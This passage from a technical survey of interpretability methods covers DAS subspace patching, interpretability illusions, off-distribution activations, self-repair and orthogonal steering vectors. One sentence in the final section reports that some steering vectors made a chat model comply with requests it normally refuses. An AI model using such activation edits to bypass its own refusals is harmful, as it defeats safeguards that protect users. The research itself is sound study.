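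They illustrate the problem with a tiny network that answers "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden activations are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8. Suppose we run it on (0, 1), where the answer is "false", and copy in $h_1$ from a run on (1, 1). If $h_1$ held the first input, the answer should become "true". But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". If we rotate the hidden axes back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates equal the two inputs. Copying the first one raises the sum to 1.88, and the answer becomes "true".

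DAS learns such a rotation. Let $h_b$ be the representation of the base input, which the experimenter edits, and $h_s$ that of the source input, from which the experimenter copies. If the columns of $P$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, patching the subspace they span gives

$$h' = h_b + PP^\top (h_s - h_b)$$

The result matches the source inside the subspace and the base everywhere else. DAS adjusts $P$ by gradient descent, without changing the network's weights, until the network's output after the patch matches the algorithm's prediction. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the patched network gives to the answer the algorithm predicts. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the network gives that answer.

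Geiger and colleagues trained a network to output "true" when two pairs of objects both match or both don't. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. In the network's first layer, DAS found subspaces for the two checks with 100% accuracy. A brute-force search over groups of whole neurons reached at most 60%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Even a perfect score doesn't establish what a subspace represents. In a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, Geiger and colleagues used DAS to find a subspace that scored 100% for whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car". But they could split this subspace almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity. The subspace stored the two words, and replacing both had the same effect as replacing the relation between them.

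They also ran DAS on untrained networks, which got the matching task right only half the time. DAS could not score above chance with small hidden layers, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because a large layer contains more random structure to search through.

### A part that exceeds the whole

Whole-state patching copies the entire representation at a site. It involves no training, so it is a natural baseline for DAS. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out that published DAS scores often exceed this baseline. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammar tasks (Arora et al., 2024), a DAS direction typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tigges et al. (2024) reported a sentiment direction that scored 109.8% on a scale where whole-state patching scores 100%.

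*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) studied a more extreme case in the language model GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete sentences such as "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, John handed some milk to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that heads in later layers read this signal. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute very little.

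Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in that block's 3,072 hidden activations that would carry the position signal. They tested patches on sentences with new names and templates, measuring how much of the right name's logit lead over the wrong one each patch removed. A score of 0% means no change, 100% means the lead disappears on average, and a negative score means it grows. Patching the direction scored 46.7%, while patching all 3,072 activations, including that direction, scored −8%.

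They explain this with a network that has one input, three hidden units and one output:

$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output always equals the input. Makelov and colleagues call the first unit disconnected because it varies with the input but does not affect the output. They call the second unit dormant because it has the same value for every input, although changing it would strongly affect the output.

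We now run the network on 1 and patch from a run on 5, along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$. The two representations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), so they differ by 4 in the first unit. The patch splits this difference equally between the first two units, adding (2, 2, 0). The representation becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. But the third unit, which carries the input to the output in every normal run, still holds 1. The patch changes the output by using a difference in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to change the second unit, which stays constant in normal runs.

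The MLP block in GPT-2 has room for many such directions because it passes its 3,072 activations through a matrix with 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the rest of the model. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of their direction that lies in those dimensions and patched along what remained, the score fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. Patching along only the removed part scored 0%. They also trained a direction on a block with random weights and added the resulting change to the real block's output. This had an even larger effect, so whether such a direction exists seems to depend on where the block sits in the network rather than on what it has learned.

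The same mechanism may explain why ROME can edit a fact at layers that don't store it, since a weight edit that works through a dormant direction doesn't need a stored fact to overwrite. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits with one-dimensional edits to the activations. When they removed the unread part of those edits, the success score fell below 0.001 out of 1.

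### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the patch seems to locate a variable but creates one instead. Several of the researchers who developed DAS disagreed. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that these effects are facts about how networks represent things. Inputs naturally vary along directions that later layers don't use, so a good direction may also have a component that those layers don't use.

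They demonstrate this with the three-unit network. Everyone agrees that the third unit carries the input to the output. The output depends on the representation only along (0, 2, 1), so the component of the third unit's direction that affects it is (0, 0.4, 0.2). In the patch from 5 into 1, this component alone moves the output to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test that exposed the direction in GPT-2 would reject the third unit too. The same calculation for the supposedly illusory direction gives 2.6, so that direction does better on the test than the third unit.

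The calculation depends on whether one rescales the read part to length 1 before patching. Rescaling restores the full effect, since both directions then become the readout direction and give an output of 5, although Wu and colleagues say it would strengthen their objection. With or without rescaling, the test does not favour the third unit. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the block has 768 outputs and different directions can have different read parts.

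Wu and colleagues also doubt that the direction in GPT-2 has much effect. After the patch, the model preferred the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, whereas their own studies with DAS routinely reach much higher accuracy. A patch can also halve the correct name's lead without changing any answer, for example by lowering its probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues reply that several attention heads share the position signal, so a single component matters if patching it removes nearly half of the lead, even if the answer rarely changes. In the experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, which Wu and colleagues reasonably criticise as overfitting. In the conference version of the illusion paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), who include the DAS researcher Atticus Geiger, say that the effect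 seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

Both sides find that the MLP block in layer 8 holds hardly any usable information about the names' positions, but that the residual stream after that layer contains it in usable form. They disagree about how to interpret an effect that appears only after a patch. Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported cases as evidence of "latent causal structure". For instance, the block might contain two subspaces for the name's position whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, because almost every MLP block between two communicating components would then have to contain such a pair.

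A pathway that becomes active only because of the patch played no part in the normal run, so it doesn't explain why GPT-2 answered "Mary" in that run. Such latent structure may well matter to an experimenter who wants to control the model.

The argument about unread directions doesn't cover every case. Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction in the residual stream, and they judge this direction to be faithful to the model's computation. It separates the two name orders well, and removing the part that the relevant attention heads don't read hardly weakens it. Yet it scored 140.7%, against 123.6% for the entire residual stream at that site.

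### Why the parts can add up to less

Tanyel and Ayvaz found a simpler explanation that covers both the direction in the MLP block and the one in the residual stream. Let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ be the difference between the two representations, and let $w$ be the gradient of the source answer's logit minus the base answer's. Copying the whole state adds $\Delta$ to the representation, which changes this logit difference by about $w \cdot \Delta$. Patching along a single direction $d$ of length 1 adds only $(d \cdot \Delta)\,d$, so its effect is about

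$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

Now choose perpendicular directions $d_1, \ldots, d_n$ that together span the whole representation. Their effects add up to

$$\sum_i (w \cdot d_i)(d_i \cdot \Delta) = w \cdot \Delta$$

which is the effect of the whole state. One part can therefore exceed the whole exactly when the other parts together move the output back. This holds to first order, meaning that it ignores the curvature of the network's response, and Tanyel and Ayvaz prove it for subspaces of any rank.

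Their example has two dimensions. The inputs differ only in the first coordinate, so $\Delta = (1, 0)$, but the output depends equally on both coordinates, so $w = (1, 1)$.

| What the experimenter patches | Change to the representation | Length of change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole state | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| direction of the actual difference | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| readout direction | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 1 |
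| halfway between those two directions | (0.854, 0.354) | 0.92 | 1.207 |
| perpendicular to the halfway direction | (0.146, −0.354) | 0.38 | −0.207 |

The halfway direction has the largest effect. It transfers slightly less of the real difference than whole-state patching does, but it also adds 0.354 to the second coordinate, even though both inputs have the same value there. The perpendicular direction subtracts the same amount. Whole-state patching makes both changes, so they cancel and leave the second coordinate unchanged.

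If the output instead depends only on the second coordinate, so that $w = (0, 1)$, copying the whole state has no effect, but copying along the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5. This is the illusion Makelov and colleagues describe, with the first coordinate as the disconnected part and the second as the dormant one. Some direction has a larger effect than the whole state whenever $w$ and $\Delta$ point in different directions, and this is the extreme case.

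The angle between them, $\theta$, determines how large the excess can be. If $d$ lies between them at an angle $\varphi$ from $\Delta$, then

$$e(d) = \|w\|\,\|\Delta\| \cos\varphi \cos(\theta - \varphi) = \tfrac12 \|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\,\bigl(\cos\theta + \cos(2\varphi - \theta)\bigr)$$

This is largest when $\varphi = \theta/2$, halfway between the two. Dividing by the effect of the whole state, $\|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\cos\theta$, gives

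$$\frac{\text{largest effect of one direction}}{\text{effect of the whole state}} = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

The ratio is 1.207 at 45 degrees, 1.5 at 60 degrees and about 3.4 at 80 degrees. In the three-unit network, the angle is about 72 degrees and the ratio is 2.08. Patching from 5 into 1 along the best direction would therefore make that network output about 9.3, although the value being copied is 5.

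The formula applies to a single pair of inputs, or to many pairs that share one readout direction. If the pairs need different readout directions, there may be no single direction that matches the effect of patching the whole state. In the name task with twenty different names, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that even the best single direction had a smaller effect than whole-state patching in every model they tested, while subspaces with 16 or more dimensions had a larger effect.

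### What the training objective selects

The network and the inputs determine the range of possible effects, and the training loss determines which effect in that range DAS learns to produce. Suppose a model gives the right answer to the source input with a probability of 80%. A patch that reproduces this has a cross-entropy loss of 0.22, while one that raises the probability to 99% has a loss of 0.01. Cross-entropy therefore favours an edit that makes the model more confident than the real input does.

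A different loss can remove this incentive. Bao et al. (2026) proposed CDAS, which uses the same kind of patch but trains it to reproduce the model's whole next-token distribution on the source input. In the example, CDAS would penalise a probability of 99% because the source run gave 80%. Tanyel and Ayvaz also tried a squared error that penalises any difference between a patch's effect and the effect of replacing the entire input.

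They compared these losses on 90 tasks, including grammar, sentiment, facts about cities and the name task, in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first trained single directions in the final representation, from which the model computes its next-token scores. The input affects the answer only through this representation, so copying all of it has the same effect as replacing the input. The table gives the effect of each learned direction as a multiple of the effect of copying the whole representation.

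| Training loss | Typical effect of the learned direction |
|---|---|
| cross-entropy | median of 1.64 to 3.00, depending on the model |
| CDAS | median of 0.91 to 1.06, depending on the model |
| squared error | median distance of 3.0% from 1 |

In 1,124 combinations of task and model, some single direction had a reliably larger effect than the whole state. Cross-entropy DAS found such a direction in 1,096 of them. Training started from the same random directions for every loss, so the loss must account for the difference in results. CDAS was less dependable than one would expect from its medians. Its effects in individual cases ranged from −0.15 to 1.95 times that of the whole state.

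In tasks with only two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, so most of the difference between two representations was perpendicular to the direction that affects the answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the angle before any training, and the formula then predicted the largest possible effect with a median error of 2.1 to 5.6%, depending on the model. They left out Gemma-2-9B because it caps its final logits, which breaks the linear approximation.

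### Effects where the whole state has none

In earlier layers, the effect of whole-state patching varies by site and has to be measured. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it for 78 tasks in the six smallest models, at the last token of each part of the sentence in every second layer. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole representation at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that a change of input could affect.

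A site might matter only in combination with another, so they also patched each site together with one other part of the sentence and measured how much the site added to the effect. Whole-state patching still had no significant positive effect at 4,630 sites, but cross-entropy DAS found a direction that changed the answer at 4,300 of them. Most of these effects were small (the median was 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input), but a map of DAS scores would still show the variable at thousands of sites where the network does not measurably use it. The check could have missed a variable that the model uses only in combinations of three or more parts of the sentence.

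Many of the excess effects came from attention. A later token's attention to a site depends on the representation there, so a patch can make the model attend to a token it would otherwise nearly ignore. For example, Qwen2.5-0.5B was given the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" and asked to judge the film. At the word "cherished" in layer 10, copying the whole state from a negative review moved the judgement by 9% of the effect of replacing the entire review, while patching only the DAS direction moved it by 86%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz fixed all later attention weights at their values from the unpatched run, the DAS effect also fell to 9%. Across the 4,300 sites, fixing these weights removed three quarters of the total DAS effect, whereas whole-state patching kept 90% of its total effect across all sites.

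CDAS did not solve this problem. It changed the answer at 3,720 of the 4,630 sites because its target is the output of the complete source run, even at sites that contribute almost nothing to it. The squared error has the same weakness if its target is the effect of replacing the whole input. When the target was instead the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, the learned effects stayed close to that target.

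An untrained edit can also have a larger effect than patching the whole state. Outside the name task, patching along the average difference between the two kinds of input had 0.88 times the total effect of whole-state patching, and patching along the average gradient had 0.93 times. Patching along the direction halfway between these two had 2.11 times the effect.

### Re-reading the CausalGym ranking

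CausalGym ranks methods for finding variables by how strongly their patches change a model's answer, and DAS comes first. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code passes the base and source token positions in the wrong order, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. On the ten unaffected tasks, DAS scored higher than whole-state patching in all 90 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600. After they corrected the code, probes and differences between averages came close to whole-state patching on the affected tasks, and DAS still scored higher than whole-state patching on every one.

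They then rebuilt the benchmark's maps in six models and compared DAS with whole-state patching at the sites where DAS scored best. DAS's excess effect at those sites accounted for the entire gap between the two methods, so DAS did not score higher by finding better sites. CausalGym had already suggested that DAS benefits from training on the model's outputs. It also reports a selectivity score, which subtracts a method's score on a control task with arbitrary labels. By that measure, DAS beat whole-state patching on the typical task only in the two smallest of nine models.

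This undermines the ranking more than the findings about language. On one rebuilt map, the model's path for passing on the information that licenses words such as "any" matched the path CausalGym described. The sentiment direction's score of 109.8% is less certain evidence of an effect above 100%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated that experiment, they got 114.7%, with an uncertainty range from 85.0% to 137.4%.

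Interchange intervention accuracy can fail to show that a learned edit has a larger effect than the whole state. If patching the whole state produces the expected answer for every test pair, a direction with three times the effect also scores 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore recommend reporting every learned effect next to the whole-state effect at the same site, and repeating the patch with attention held fixed. This takes at most five patched runs of the model per test pair, far less work than training the direction.

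### Small, strong and still mixed

Patching one direction is a minimal edit by several of the definitions in the first section. It has rank one, it can be confined to a single site, and it is never longer than the whole-state edit, because it adds only one component of the same difference. Even when such an edit has a larger effect than the whole-state edit, its small rank and large effect don't show that it has separated the variable from everything around it. In the two-dimensional example, patching the strongest direction also changes a coordinate that doesn't differ between the inputs.

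Matching the whole-state effect doesn't show that a direction belongs to the variable either. In the table, the edit along the readout direction is the shortest with an effect of exactly 1, but it transfers only half of the real difference and makes up for the rest by adding 0.5 to the second coordinate. The illusory direction in the three-unit network also matches the whole-state effect exactly. Tanyel and Ayvaz accept that their comparison measures the size of an effect and cannot establish whether a direction belongs to the variable.

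A partial edit can also have a larger effect than copying the whole state when it correctly isolates one variable. Suppose two inputs differ in two variables, each with its own coordinate, so that $\Delta = (1, 1)$, and the variables push the answer in opposite directions, with $w = (2, -1)$. Copying the whole state has an effect of 2 − 1 = 1, while patching only the first coordinate isolates the first variable and has an effect of 2. Whole-state patching is the wrong standard for isolation here because it changes both variables. For the same reason, it fails by design on tests like RAVEL's that require a city's other attributes to stay the same.

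An experimenter can separate these explanations by choosing inputs that differ in only one variable. In CausalGym's subject-verb agreement tests, the paired sentences differ in both the noun and its number, such as "senators" and "minister". If changing the noun pushed the answer the wrong way, a direction that isolated number should have a larger effect than the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the pairs so that only the number changed, as in "senators" and "senator", and trained new directions in the final representation. Cross-entropy DAS still had a larger effect than whole-state patching in all 84 combinations of task and model, by about as much as before.

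## Does an edited network still work in its normal way?

When an experimenter copies a whole representation from another input, the later layers at least receive activations that the network computed itself. Editing only part of a representation may create a combination of activations that no input produces, and the later layers will still compute an answer from it.

### Combining two normal states

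Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose a representation has two activations, and the representations of all inputs of one kind fill a disc of radius $r$ centred on zero. One input has the representation $(0, r)$ and another has $(r, 0)$, both on the edge of the disc. Copying only the first activation from the second input into the first gives $(r, r)$, at a distance of

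$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = \sqrt2\, r$$

from the centre. This is well outside the disc, although each activation has a normal value.

That edit has length $r$ and produces an abnormal representation. Copying both activations would produce a normal representation, but the edit would be longer, with length $\sqrt2\,r$.

Grant and colleagues prove that such swaps always produce states the network can normally reach only if every combination of the activations' normal values can occur. If the region of normal states is convex (without dents or holes), it must therefore be a box with sides parallel to the axes.

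They also tested three common ways of editing representations in language models. The first adds the average difference between two kinds of input to a representation. The second replaces a representation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The third is Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to patch. They compared edited representations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, edited representations were further from natural ones than natural ones were from each other. This is most surprising for the autoencoder, since its reconstruction is supposed to leave the representation unchanged.

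### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some divergence is harmless, so Grant and colleagues don't conclude that these methods are invalid. An edit may move a representation in a direction that doesn't affect later layers. Or the later layers may use only the sign of a variable. Suppose such a variable is usually 3 when a second variable is high and 1 when the second variable is low. Copying the 1 into an input where the second variable is high creates a new combination, but the sign is still positive, so the output stays the same.

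Divergence is pernicious when it supports a false claim about how the network normally works. This can happen through a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive in normal runs but becomes active after an edit, as the dormant direction in GPT-2's MLP block did. Grant and colleagues illustrate it with a network that has four activations and computes the score

$$s = [0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5]_+ + [h_2 - 0.5]_+ + [h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4]_+$$

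where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each bracket is one unit. The network puts an input in class A if $s$ is positive and in class B if it is zero. There are two normal inputs of each class, and an experimenter tries to turn B into A by adding the average difference between the classes, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$.

| Input | Representation | Length of edit | First unit | Second unit | Third unit |
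|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | – | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | – | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 plus average difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0.87 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B2 plus average difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 with the shortest edit that scores 0.25 | (0.31, 0.31, 0.69, −0.31) | 0.63 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

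The network now classifies both edited inputs as A, as the experimenter predicted. But B1 gets its whole score from the third unit, which is inactive for every normal input. The edit created a new way for the network to reach A, so the experimenter would be wrong to think they had found how it normally recognises A.

The edit to B2 activates the first unit, as A1 does, but only because the fourth activation is 0.5. That activation is zero in both normal A inputs. Grant and colleagues recommend checking for units that become active only after an edit. This check would detect the problem with B1 but not the one with B2.

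Looking for a smaller edit makes the problem worse. The shortest edit that gives B1 a score of 0.25, the lower of the two normal scores for A, works entirely through the third unit. Turning B1 into A1, a state the network does reach, takes a longer edit, of length 1.

A hidden pathway can also cause a dormant change, which appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and an activation that represents the context. After the edit to B1, the network outputs A when the context is 0.7 but C when it is 0.8. Without the edit, it outputs C only when the context exceeds 1.25. An experimenter who tested only low context values would not notice the difference.

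### Keeping edits close to normal

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of DAS. For each patch, they collect natural representations in which the variables already have the values that the patch should produce, and average them to get a target $h_{CL}$. The penalty on the patched representation $\hat h$ is

$$\tfrac12\|\hat h - h_{CL}\|^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat h, h_{CL})$$

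so it is lowest when the two are equal. In a Boundless DAS experiment on a language model, giving this penalty a small weight reduced the earth mover's distance without reducing accuracy.

They then trained small classifiers on synthetic data with ten classes and applied the penalty only within the subspaces that DAS was learning, without training on the outputs. The distance along the relevant features fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The learned subspaces also worked better on groups of classes that were not used to learn them.

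Grant and colleagues acknowledge that these synthetic settings are simple and that the penalty reduces harmless divergence along with the pernicious kind. They have no reliable way to tell the two apart. The penalty also depends on a good standard of what is normal, as a plausibility constraint on a counterfactual explanation does. For example, in the four-activation network, the average of the two A inputs is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, which scores zero and so belongs to class B.

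Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from normal states can identify the harmful edits. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, because nobody knows which edits succeed through such pathways in an ordinary model. The planted pathways were inactive on every test prompt. After an edit, Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off to see whether the edit's success had depended on them.

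Each detector's score is how often it ranked a success that depended on a planted pathway above a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. Two measures of distance from nearby normal representations scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task about gendered pronouns, and no more than 0.62 on any task. On the pronoun task, successes that depended on the planted pathway tended to be closer to normal states than genuine ones were. The size of an edit and the edited state's distance from normal states are therefore both poor guides to whether the network is working normally.

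Liu and Chen's own test examines later layers instead. It restricts each neuron there to the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the edit's effect disappears. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of their normal ranges, but 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was abnormal.

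DAS readily used the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when these pathways pushed neurons out of range, 81 to 100% of DAS's successful edits depended mainly on them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on out-of-range activity. The figure was about 30% in one experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, in which Liu and Chen had prevented DAS from using the genuine direction. Hidden pathways that push neurons out of range may be rare in practice, unless an experimenter searches somewhere that doesn't contain the real variable. The test could easily have missed hidden pathways that keep neurons in range.

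### Self-repair

Experimenters also remove components to see whether the output changes. Later layers can make up for the loss, so the output may stay the same even if the network normally uses the component.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied how a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family completes 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, and measured how much each later layer then contributed to the logit of the model's original answer. When they did this to an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower this logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

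McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads, but researchers now usually call it self-repair. An earlier suggestion was that models learn it from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without dropout, which rules this out as a general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several families of models when they removed single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to a logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up for the other 0.3. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next, sometimes exceeding the removed head's contribution.

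Perhaps 30% of the apparent repair came from normalisation, which divides the representation by its overall size before the model computes its logits. Removing a head usually makes the representation smaller, so normalisation amplifies what remains, without any other component taking over the head's work. Rushing and Nanda warn that other apparent repairs may also be by-products of putting the model in an abnormal state.

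Some later components lower the logit of an answer that earlier ones raise. If one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in GPT-2 Small's name task to two heads of this kind.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of opposition explains self-repair much more widely. In four models that judged statements true or false, they changed one or two key neurons gradually instead of deleting them. The contribution of a later component $r$ to the verdict followed a nearly straight line,

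$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

where $\lambda = 1$ leaves the key neurons at their normal values and $\lambda = -1$ gives them their values on the matching statement with the opposite truth value. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the key neurons. On this account, nothing new starts up after a removal. An opposing influence that was there all along just gets weaker. The evidence comes mainly from one task, in which the model gives its verdict in a single token.

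On their scale, "removing" a neuron by setting it to 0 can be an unusually large change. Suppose a key neuron has a value of 6 on a true statement and 4 on the matching false one. The neutral value is 5, so setting the neuron to 0 moves it five times as far from neutral as the false statement does.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a clear case of the same problem. Setting 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the right answer's lead on questions about capital cities by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the neurons had nearly the same values on every question. The model's performance depended on those constant values, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

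*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead describes real backups. In GPT-2 Small's name task, removing the three main heads that copy the right name reduced that name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, while eight backup heads increased their total contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues also held the backups at their normal outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as removing each separately, added up. Ahmad and colleagues reply that seven heads in this circuit follow their straight line, and that all seven oppose the main heads. Under either account, removing the main heads alone makes them look much less important than they are.

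*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing a block of a vision model with making equally large changes unrelated to what the block computed. The network's compensation depended on the block's content rather than on the size of the change.

### When either component is enough

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) connects these findings to two old problems for counterfactual theories of causation. In overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have broken it. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she had missed. Mueller counts self-repair as an example of preemption.

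Two small networks show the difference. In both, the input $x$ is 0 or 1, and the output $Y$ should equal $x$.

$$\text{Overdetermination:}\quad A = x, \qquad B = x, \qquad Y = \min(1,\, A + B)$$

$$\text{Preemption:}\quad A = x, \qquad B = x(1 - A), \qquad Y = A + B$$

When $x$ is 1, the networks respond to edits as follows.

| Edit | $Y$ with overdetermination | $Y$ with preemption |
|---|---|---|
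| none | 1 | 1 |
| set $A$ to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| set $B$ to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| set $A$ to 0 and hold $B$ at its normal value | 1 | 0 |
| set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |

An experimenter who removed one component at a time would conclude that neither network uses $A$ or $B$. Yet in the first network, both components carry $x$ perfectly and the output depends only on them. Small changes have no effect there either, because the output stays at 1 until $A + B$ falls below 1. The gradient is zero, so there is no readout direction to follow.

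A search for the smallest edit can still succeed in the first network if it covers both components. The shortest edit that lowers the output to 0.5 subtracts 0.75 from each component and has length 1.06. An edit to $A$ alone would have to lower $A$ to −0.5, a value it never has in a normal run.

Mueller recommends activating components when they are inactive, as well as removing them when they are active. This works in both networks, since setting either $A$ or $B$ to 1 when $x$ is 0 changes the output to 1. But in the preemption network, $B$ is 0 in every normal run, so setting it to 1 activates a hidden pathway in Grant and colleagues' sense. The edit correctly shows what $B$ can do, but $B$ plays no part in the network's normal answers.

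In 2024, Mueller knew of examples of preemption in language models but not of simultaneous overdetermination in large models, where the effects of components usually add up and each remains detectable. Yavuz has since come closer to finding an example of overdetermination by testing every subset of 12 selected neurons in three small models on two-step questions. In 17 of the 28 cases where changing all 12 neurons made the model prefer a particular wrong answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so alone. This doesn't show that either subset was enough to maintain the original answer.

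Preemption is also easier to look for, because an experimenter can remove the known components first and then see which others have become important. Gong and colleagues found the backups in the name task this way. Their ranking scored 0.94 at separating backup heads from other heads, while the best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.67. Guessing would score 0.5. They also prove that a component's activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone can all fail to distinguish a backup from an irrelevant component. With overdetermination, there may be no known component to remove first, so the experimenter has to test combinations.

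Later layers can cancel a small edit, so a null result doesn't show that the network makes no use of the edited part. The network may still rely on the same property at that site in every normal run. But the null result can count against a claim that editing the site controls the output, as in *Lagged Coupling*.

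## Is there only one minimal edit, and when must it match the true variable?

When a score is a weighted sum of activations, there is a unique shortest edit that raises it by a given amount. Infinitely many longer edits raise it by the same amount, because adding any vector perpendicular to the readout direction leaves the score unchanged. In a representation with 2,048 activations, those perpendicular vectors fill 2,047 dimensions. Very different edits can therefore have the same effect on the score, and which one is smallest depends on how distance is measured.

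### Hundreds of directions with one effect

Jacob G-W (2024), in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, looked for such edits in Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small language model with 2,048 activations at each site. The experiment started with a steering vector of length 7 that made the model answer in Python code when added at layer 8. Gradient descent then trained a second vector to produce the same average activations at layer 16 as the first. After every step, the procedure removed any part of the second vector that lay along the first, so the two stayed perpendicular. Each later vector had to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

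More than 800 of these vectors made the model write code, mostly Python but sometimes another language. From about the 1,030th on, most vectors either produced refusals or made the model comply with a request it would normally refuse. After the 1,558th, the vectors shrank toward zero.

The new vectors were much longer than the original, with lengths of about 20, and some stopped working when Jacob G-W scaled them down to length 7. The original was therefore the smallest edit found, but shorter alternatives may exist because the training did not penalize length.

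Readers of the post proposed several explanations. In the simplest, the model has one direction for code, and every vector contains a little of it plus a lot of noise that later layers mostly ignore. The average of 20 code vectors produced a refusal, probably because it was too short. Averaging $n$ perpendicular vectors of equal length divides the length by $\sqrt n$, which here leaves about $20/\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$. Multiplying the average by $\sqrt n$ brought the code back, so the refusal no longer seemed to contradict this explanation.

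The squared cosines between a direction and a set of mutually perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1. If 800 such vectors all have the same cosine with the direction, that cosine is at most $1/\sqrt{800} \approx 0.035$, so adding one of length 20 moves the representation at most 0.7 along the direction.

If this explanation is right, a vector of length 0.7 that points straight along the shared direction should be enough to make the model write code, although it would be only a tenth as long as the original. About 5% of random vectors of length 20 should also work, because they move the representation at least 0.7 in that direction. Both predictions are easy to test. If both fail, the vectors must produce the same behaviour in more than one way.

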